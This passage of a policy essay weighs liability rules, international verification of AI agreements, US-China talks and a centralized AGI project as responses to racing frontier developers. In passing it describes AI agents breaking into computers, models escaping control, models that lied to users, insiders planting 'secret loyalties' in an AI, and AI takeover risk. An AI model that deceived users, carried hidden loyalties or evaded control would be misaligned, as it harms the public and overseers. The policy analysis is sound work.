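*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favors something similar for AI, with strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Under exclusive liability, only the developer owes damages, so victims know whom to sue and one policy can cover the claim. The limit makes the risk insurable, but it can remove much of the developer's incentive to be careful. A $16 billion cap would reduce the trillion-dollar developer's expected payment from $10 billion to $160 million. A better system would require developers to buy as much insurance as insurers can credibly pay out, add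 a shared layer of coverage, and leave each developer's remaining assets at risk.

### Proving whose model did it

A victim normally has to show that the developer's model caused the harm. This may be easy when a company's own agents break into a computer, because the company has records of what they did. It is much harder after an engineered epidemic, because the attacker may have used several models, or an open-weight model on a private computer that kept no records. A developer can also argue that a rival's model would have given the same help.

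Courts have already dealt with harm that couldn't be traced to a particular company. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken a harmful drug, DES, decades earlier, and nobody could tell which manufacturer had made her pills. The California Supreme Court let such victims collect from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The same rule could compensate victims of AI, but it would be a poor way to encourage care. With five equally large developers, each would pay a fifth of the damages even if it had been careful and its model wasn't involved, so a careless developer would escape four-fifths of the cost of the harm it caused. A single project would remove most of the doubt about whom to sue.

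A developer can contribute to harm too indirectly for any court to hold it liable. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its methods, which helps others catch up and pushes the leaders to hurry. If one of these other developers later causes a disaster, the first would not be liable.

### American law relies on old rules

The Trump administration has made existing liability law a large part of its AI safety policy. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. But courts have decided few cases about rogue AI agents, and it is unclear how careful developers must be or how they share responsibility with users. The federal position described by The Fulcrum, a news site, would narrow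 liability because it holds that developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools.

Courts have started to apply product liability to AI, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge let a claim proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. The judge accepted that the app could be a product, but that ruling does not establish that the company is liable. The case also involved a known victim who had used the product, unlike most of the catastrophes that concern Weil.

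Hacking by AI agents raises another difficulty, because many criminal laws require intent and legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law could adapt to AI, but urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

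- The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI companies. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn and strict liability among the grounds. In some cases a court could infer that a design defect caused the harm, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.
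- A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). When Hawley announced it, the test for developers was reckless design, which is harder to prove than negligence.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.

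The Senate's duty-of-care draft could also affect lawsuits, but its main purpose is to give officials power over releases.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) comes closest to Weil's view of strict liability. It would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. The bill would exempt ordinary software companies, universities and users. But victims of a $10 trillion disaster would still have a claim against a company that couldn't pay it.

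### Europe's new rules and the missing directive

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money that the agent loses. Victims must still show a defect, though courts can presume one when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. In most countries, a developer will have a defense if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That could protect the maker of a misaligned model that had passed every known test.

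Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The break-ins of 2026 revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. One Green member wanted them to cover testing and development, while a center-right member said the AI Act was enough. Sam Altman has floated liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

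In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members see a gap in protection for people and businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because its fines go to public authorities rather than victims.

### What liability cannot remove from a race

Even under perfect liability, a developer would still gain by beating its rivals. In Gan's model, if each of three racing developers took full account of the risk it created, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 33 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule on speed. The developers would use about 3 percent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50 percent.

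Gan does not model lawsuits, so reading these figures as the effect of liability is an inference. Damages that also covered the public's losses, which the model leaves out, could slow developers more. But in the model, no developer could pay damages after a catastrophe. Liability could therefore slow developers only if they paid beforehand, through insurance premiums or damages for near misses, and if those payments reflected the true danger.

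Liability can help with coordination if the expected damages are large enough to penalize racing. But developers don't learn from lawsuits how fast the others are moving, and lawsuits can make companies less willing to share what they know, because an employee's written warning may become evidence in court. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages so that its investigators can concentrate on causes. An information-sharing compact for AI would probably need similar protection.

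Liability may lower the chance that each new model is dangerously misaligned, if developers know how to make models safer. It limits how many developers train models only by making training too expensive for some of them.

Unilateral release is harder to deter because a developer calculates its expected damages from its own estimate of the danger. Suppose a release could do $100 billion of harm. Four developers put the chance at 5 percent, so each expects to owe $5 billion. The fifth puts it at 0.1 percent and expects to owe $100 million, so it goes ahead. An insurer could correct the mistake by charging a premium based on its own estimate, but only if the developer needed coverage before the release, since a court judgment afterward can't retrieve published weights.

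How well liability works also depends on where the developer keeps its assets. An American harmed by weights published in China might win in an American court and still collect nothing. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's liability judgments, and warns that strict rules in one country could otherwise push AI development into another.

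## Can international agreements bind developers in different countries?

A country's speed limits, licenses and damages have little force against developers abroad. Even if the United States regulated its own developers perfectly, it would still be racing China and could not tell whether Chinese developers had slowed down. Any misaligned or dangerous model they built could harm Americans. A single national project would also face these foreign rivals.

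Restraint in one country can raise the total danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of racing companies to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The best common rule in the earlier model cut capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power. A leader that adopted this rule while the follower went at full speed would lose its lead after about 14 months.

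In this model, two of the rules that Lifland and colleagues describe make a catastrophe more likely than having no rule. If we ignore the follower, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and making researchers use older models lowers it to 68 percent. But the chance that either country causes a catastrophe rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the limit on models. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when its models are most dangerous, and the follower uses that time to catch up and build equally dangerous models. Spreading the delay more evenly works better. If the leader uses 5 percent of its computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout the period, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe falls to 41 percent.

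These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country completes its takeoff. If both countries continue until they complete theirs, the chance of catastrophe under that last rule is 86 percent. Gan treats each country as a single developer, so the results apply equally to a regulated industry and to a national project moving at the same pace.

### The dispute of 1946

The US government faced a similar choice after the Second World War. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led a committee on controlling atomic energy. Five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, advised the committee. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of their thinking.

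The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 rejected a treaty under which countries would run their own nuclear industries, promise not to build bombs and admit inspectors. The same mines, reactors and enrichment plants could supply either a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended. This would require many intrusive inspectors, and governments would resent them. The report also doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work, and inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they inspected. Even if no country cheated, countries competing to build nuclear industries would suspect one another.

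The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do its own research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under license. Violations would be much easier to recognize, because any enrichment plant the authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would alert everyone else without gaining much of a lead.

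President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy all bombs first and then discuss controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto and rejected foreign ownership of its nuclear industry. At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

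The Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs, and the Soviet proposal would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check on the Soviets. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any version, so the episode is weak evidence of whether an international authority would have worked. But it shows that shared ownership doesn't remove the need for trust, since one side still has to give up an advantage first.

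### What inspectors have managed since

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, took the approach the consultants had rejected. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them but keep their own nuclear industries, and IAEA inspectors check that they do not divert material to bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Inspections are not the only reason the number stayed low, because many countries also relied on American protection.

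The failures fit the 1946 report fairly well. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment program while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and outsiders learned how large the program was only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but these apply only in countries that accept them. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration, but other governments could not make it comply. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Many members do not recognize the withdrawal, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that no other country has used the exit clause.

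The treaty is only a partial test of the report's argument because its inspectors mainly monitor countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other in 1988, first under a treaty on medium-range missiles and later under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite and send inspectors to its bases. This worked for decades, but the last treaty in the series has expired, after Russia suspended its participation. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it by running a huge weapons program, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted.

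Rivals can therefore verify limits on large objects they can count. The consultants were too pessimistic about inspection in general, but they were right that it is much harder when legal and illegal work look the same.

### Is AI harder to inspect than a reactor?

Legal and illegal work look even more alike in AI. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear facilities are visible and have few uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often the same. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also see military and commercial secrets.

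Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. That could help prevent wars, but it would do little about the four problems of having many developers, because a misaligned civilian model can be as dangerous as a military one.

Rivals also have trouble judging who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments might each believe the other was about to overtake it. A model's weights are also easy to copy and hide, unlike a stockpile of plutonium.

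Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors can count chips, so an AI treaty could track them the way earlier treaties tracked uranium and missiles.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), is the most detailed survey of the options for verifying such agreements. They assume that a government with ample resources is trying to cheat. The table combines their November 2024 estimates with the obvious uses of intelligence gathering.

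| Method | What it could detect | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, with inspectors and cameras in data centers | Declared chips that disappear or move | Misses smuggled or secretly made chips | Usable at once if governments allow access |
| Signals that show where a chip is | A chip far from its declared site | A cheater who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location | Needs more secure chips |
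| Records of computing use | Enough unexplained computing time for a forbidden training run | Checking the records can expose secrets | Needs years of work |
| Tamper-proof device attached to each chip | Work that doesn't match the declaration | A skilled state may defeat it | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Tests of a model in a secure computing environment | A developer that submits a different model from the one it uses | Tests can't yet establish many important properties | Early versions nearly ready, but perhaps not secure against states |
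| Satellites and other intelligence | Large secret data centers, unusual chip purchases | Misses small or well-hidden sites | In use for other purposes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, false records | Somebody has to be willing to talk | Usable now |

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. A register of chips shows only where they are, so inspectors also need to know what they are being used for. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can account for 95 percent of them, the unexplained 5 percent equals 500 chips running full-time that month. Inspectors then have to decide whether that is enough for a forbidden training run.

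Inspectors could check the records by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. But they would have to do this in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, and none exists. A simpler method is to limit how much data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions, but thousands of chips could not efficiently be used together to train a model. Inspectors could enforce this limit with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code.

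Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice. Most of the methods they describe need years of development, but physical access can replace the technology that isn't ready. Their conclusion therefore depends on governments opening their data centers to foreign inspectors, and foreign inspection was a large part of what the Soviet Union resisted in 1946.

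### Why agreements run out of time

Detecting a violation helps only if the other country can respond before the cheater wins. In Gan's main example, the leader and the follower agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. This learning accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first, but the follower has less left to learn as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

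The longer both countries comply with the pause, the less time the follower would need to catch up by cheating, because both keep adding chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months, although the gap between the countries' AI models hasn't changed.

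Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out in time, it resumes its own development and both get 1. If the chance of catching the cheater in time is c, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2c on average, which is no better than complying once c reaches 32 percent.

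Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheater, and w the number of months available to respond. The chance of exposing a cheater in time is

1 − e^(−mw),

which reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383. With 12 months to respond, m must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can't exceed 0.0556. The response time must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than the agreement is worth to it.

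Deterrence in this sense is quite weak, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government would need about six times as much monitoring to make cheating fail nine times out of ten.

The table shows how long the agreement would last under other assumptions.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
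| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and both verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost to the end of the pause, because by month 31.8 too little time remains for a cheater to catch up. Cheap monitoring would also let a leader start an agreement with a follower that has as much computing power. Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and therefore more valuable, without making cheating easier. The effect of faster chip growth suggests that a treaty should limit new chips as well as training, although both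 countries would lose useful computing power.

### How much to trust the clock

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so month 18.9 is not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. The result that response time shrinks is more reliable because it follows from the growth of computing power.

Even that matters only if the cheater benefits immediately from overtaking the leader. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader but then has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, this follower has no reason to cheat.

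The example also assumes less danger than the rest of the model. If Gan uses the model's own risks, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough that the leader's threat to restart it is believable, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is only about 25 percent, cooperation is worth so little that, at the original cost of monitoring, the agreement ends almost immediately. Governments therefore have to fear a race enough to pay for inspections but still be willing to restart one if the other side cheats.

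Gan assumes that each country would prefer to cheat if it could get away with it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing isn't even in the likely winner's interest, because it raises the risk of preventive war and of losing control of AI, and the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. If they are right, the situation is closer to an assurance game, and the countries need much less monitoring. For example, if undetected cheating were worth 2.8 instead of 3.2 in Gan's example, a response time of 3.3 months would be enough.

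Governments act on what they believe, though. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. A leader who thinks the winner will dominate the world will see a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger makes winning worthless.

### Standards, caps and bans

Agreements that set standards require the least of governments. Each country would supervise its own developers under common minimum rules, and the others would check its regulator instead of every company. Aviation already works somewhat like this, since the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home country's safety authority falls below international standards. Belfield's proposal to withhold chips from countries without certified AI regulation would provide a similar penalty. Common standards could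 reduce dangerous releases and make each new model less likely to be misaligned. They would be easier to agree on because no country would have to give up its place in the race, but the race would continue.

A cap on the computing power of each training run would slow the race and reduce the number of highly capable models that might be misaligned. But a fixed cap allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what previously took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* therefore describes its proposed cap as unlikely to stop progress.

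Governments could keep lowering the cap on training compute, but lower caps are harder to enforce. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 5,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only six days for a run of 10²⁴, the limit Hausenloy and colleagues proposed. Scher and Thiergart warn that cheaters could also spread a run over several small sites, so inspectors might have to watch even modest data centers.

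A temporary ban on all capability research would deal with all four problems while it lasted, though not with models that already exist. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent with a 12-month pause in both countries and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance, mostly because the follower does less safety research and still has to complete its own takeoff. A ban therefore achieves much more if both countries have to use the time to make their AI safer.

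It is also the hardest of the three to verify. Researchers can test ideas for better algorithms on a few chips, so a limit on large training runs would not cover these tests. A country also gains the most by cheating while its rival makes no progress.

### How the limits could end

Most proposals treat limits as temporary but give little detail about what should end them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and finds none that ends when it has achieved its purpose. These agreements mostly specify how long they last and how a dissatisfied country can leave. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed defenses against terrorists and rogue states.

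The paper grades several conditions under which countries might relax a cap on computing power:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Shows that the danger has fallen | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
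| A joint global project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress on safety is the best reason to relax the limits, but governments would have to agree on how to measure it. They might require a capable model to withstand expert attacks for a set number of hours. In one such test, nobody got a system to produce harmful answers in all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of attempts, but when the public could try, several people managed it within five days. An absence of incidents is easier to observe, but it is weak evidence about the safety of more capable models, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

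The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the notice period matches this so that members could react if an outsider started building one.

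Writing the conditions later makes the agreement easier to sign now, but it gives every large member a veto over the next stage. A country that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Five years is also much longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example. The comparison is loose, because a cap is not a complete pause, but it suggests negotiators should try to make monitoring cheaper before the agreement begins.

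### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are far from agreeing on any such limits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November.

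Before that month's summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a channel for the two countries to quickly alert each other if one of their models was involved in a serious incident. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Bessent also hoped the two countries would compare how they test models, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

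Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work. It is unclear whether the formal AI dialogue promised for November took place.

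An incident channel could still be valuable. If one country's models escaped and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning could limit the damage and keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel wouldn't slow AI development or let either side check what the other reports. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting missiles nine years later, which would be far too long a wait if AI keeps advancing at its present speed.

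Chips may be the hardest subject to agree on. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) calls new American restrictions on AI chips a test of the improved relationship, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the summit left the dispute over chips and export controls unresolved. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, so export controls could give the United States more time to respond to cheating. They also concentrate chips in fewer countries, which makes inspection easier. But China has less reason to accept a treaty that would lock in its disadvantage, just as the Soviet Union had little reason to accept the Baruch Plan.

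### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking an agreement that includes more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to secure during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

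The compact would be an agreement on standards. Its incident reports and independent checks could reduce the danger from misaligned models and reckless releases, especially if governments wrote them into national law. None of the four aims limits how fast developers may advance AI, even though Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction. The G20 also has no inspectors and no power to punish members, so the compact would bind developers only as far as each government chose to enforce it.

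Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a better forum than a meeting of allies. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). London-based Google DeepMind therefore faces no British licensing law for frontier AI for now.

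## What would a single project solve, and what would it make worse?

The main attraction of centralization is that the head of a single project can order its staff to stop, whereas licenses, lawsuits and treaties are attempts to influence developers from outside.

### The case for one project

With no domestic rivals, a single project could test a model for longer, or pause, without losing customers or breaking antitrust law. It would probably have fewer chances to produce a misaligned model, and if it withheld a dangerous one, no other domestic developer could release something similar.

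Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government project could also set one list of thresholds for pausing and keep to it, because no domestic competitor could pull ahead by ignoring them.

Forethought's 2026 proposal for an international project is probably the best recent case for a monopoly. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. A monopoly could also hold back dangerous uses of AI while pursuing helpful ones. To get well ahead of any competitor, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought would accept AGI arriving sooner in return for more control over when its development stops and starts.

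### Rivals inside and outside the project

Teams within a single project may still race one another for computing power and promotion. The US nuclear weapons program had no domestic rival, yet in 1952 the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with the one at Los Alamos. But a director who can see competing teams' work can require them to share it and can stop rewarding whoever finishes first. A single project should therefore still prevent most domestic racing. That is a large gain over today's race but a small one over a well-regulated industry, because in Gan's model developers under a binding speed limit go no faster than a monopoly would.

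Foreign rivals are a bigger problem. Davidson and Hadshar found it unclear whether a single American project would intensify or ease the race with China. Pooling the companies' computing power could enlarge the American lead, which would let the project slow down later without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy and less varied research could also slow the American project.

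One commenter thought this slowness was the most important argument for centralization, since it would leave more time to solve alignment. The commenter cited fusion research, arguing that it slowed drastically after governments concentrated their money on one reactor design. Others doubted this, because fusion also had to wait for better magnets and computers. Davidson and Hadshar's side called the position reasonable but did not want a delay that also made the project less competent. A delay in one country also helps less if foreign rivals use it to catch up.

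Politicians may not want a slow project anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government that created a project to beat China would find it awkward to pause when the danger was greatest, even with a comfortable lead.

The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb. By late 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the work continued. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and AI differs from a bomb in many ways. But the precedent is still a warning that the power to stop a project does little good if its leaders don't want to use it.

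### Davidson and Hadshar's tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar concluded that centralization would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power without making an AI takeover much less likely. They thought regulation could control the worst of the racing among American developers, and that competition over safety would offset some of the rest. They were less confident in this conclusion than in their view that the question was unsettled, and they listed the main ways they could be wrong.

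| They could be wrong if ... | Replies and later developments |
|---|---|
| Only a single project could protect its models from theft | A critic said that the least secure developer determines everyone's security |
| Regulation could not restrain American developers | The United States still has no licensing law for AI |
| China could not speed up much in response | China has fewer advanced chips, but its best open-weight models are only months behind |
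| A single project could have reliable checks on its power | Forethought has since proposed several for an international project |
| Misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous technology mattered much more than concentrated power | Several critics think so |
| A very good single project became achievable, or only bad versions of the alternative did | A critic expected the US government to put a reckless person in charge |
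| Centralization was inevitable | Rising costs favor fewer projects, but not necessarily one |

The fifth possibility matters most. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, and they acknowledged that many people put it higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project would cut this risk by a quarter but add four percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralization would then reduce the total risk only if the misalignment risk is above 16 percent. At 8 percent, it would remove two points of risk and add four, while at 40 percent it would remove ten and add the same four. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about centralization because they estimate the misalignment risk differently. Davidson and Hadshar doubted, however, that a single project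 would lower the risk of an AI takeover by even a quarter.

Davidson moved somewhat toward the critics in a later exchange. One critic pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the critic, had used them anyway because they were so capable. This was evidence against the hope that customers would reward the safest developer. Davidson agreed, and was also more worried about racing than before, but did not expect a typical government project to do much better. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also thought two were probably better than six.

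Forethought's 2026 proposal tentatively argues that an international project would be better than even regulated private companies. The earlier essay mainly considered an American project, whereas partner countries in an international one could restrain the US government, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other. But the 2026 proposal also lists concentration of power among the main concerns.

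### How one project would concentrate power

When there are several developers, each has many people outside it who know how to build frontier AI and have a reason to expose its misconduct. A single project would employ most of these people. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a few insiders could then more easily give an AI "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to favor those insiders over everyone else. A single project would also make it harder for dissenters to leave. A group of OpenAI employees who disagreed with the company's direction left and founded Anthropic, but under a legal monopoly they would have had to change fields or emigrate.

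A monopoly also has less reason to share what it builds. Competing developers have to sell their best models or lose customers, while a single project could keep its best models for itself and its friends. A critic thought people could easily wait a few more years for better AI. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the imbalance during those years between people with advanced AI and people without it could make a coup easier.

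The project would also be closer to the head of government, because a US president can work much more closely with one project than with six. A government project would probably keep much of its work secret, especially during a race, so voters and legislators would have little chance to object.

Some critics compare a single AI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts people who mean to use it for good. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can refuse to work with them, vote them out or take them to court. Someone with enough power can ignore these pressures, and such a position also attracts people who want power for its own sake. Even under a kind ruler, everyone else would depend on the ruler's goodwill. A handful of projects could pose a similar danger if they colluded, but each would still have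 some reason to resist the others.

Power could also become concentrated without a monopoly. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls for nationalization in October 2026 because a few very rich people now control the technology. If one company's AI began improving itself much faster than its rivals', that company could pull far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar think outside oversight could prevent this, along with rules requiring the leader to sell cheap access to its models or sell slightly older models to competitors. They admit that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch secret loyalties.

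Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, the world's government. A private company is less likely to gain that much power, because its own government has more force and could take it over. Nobody inside the country could take over a government project in this way. Forethought therefore favors a project controlled by several democracies, under temporary rules that they would have to renegotiate.

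Its proposal adds physical checks to the voting rules. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require agreement from two-thirds of the founders. These checks are stronger than a written promise, if engineers can make them work. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a worldwide project could become powerful compared with any single country that signed.

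### The Manhattan Trap

The most common reason for a national project is to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost everything) before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this reasoning is self-defeating. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman take both assumptions as given, without defending them, and ask what else would follow.

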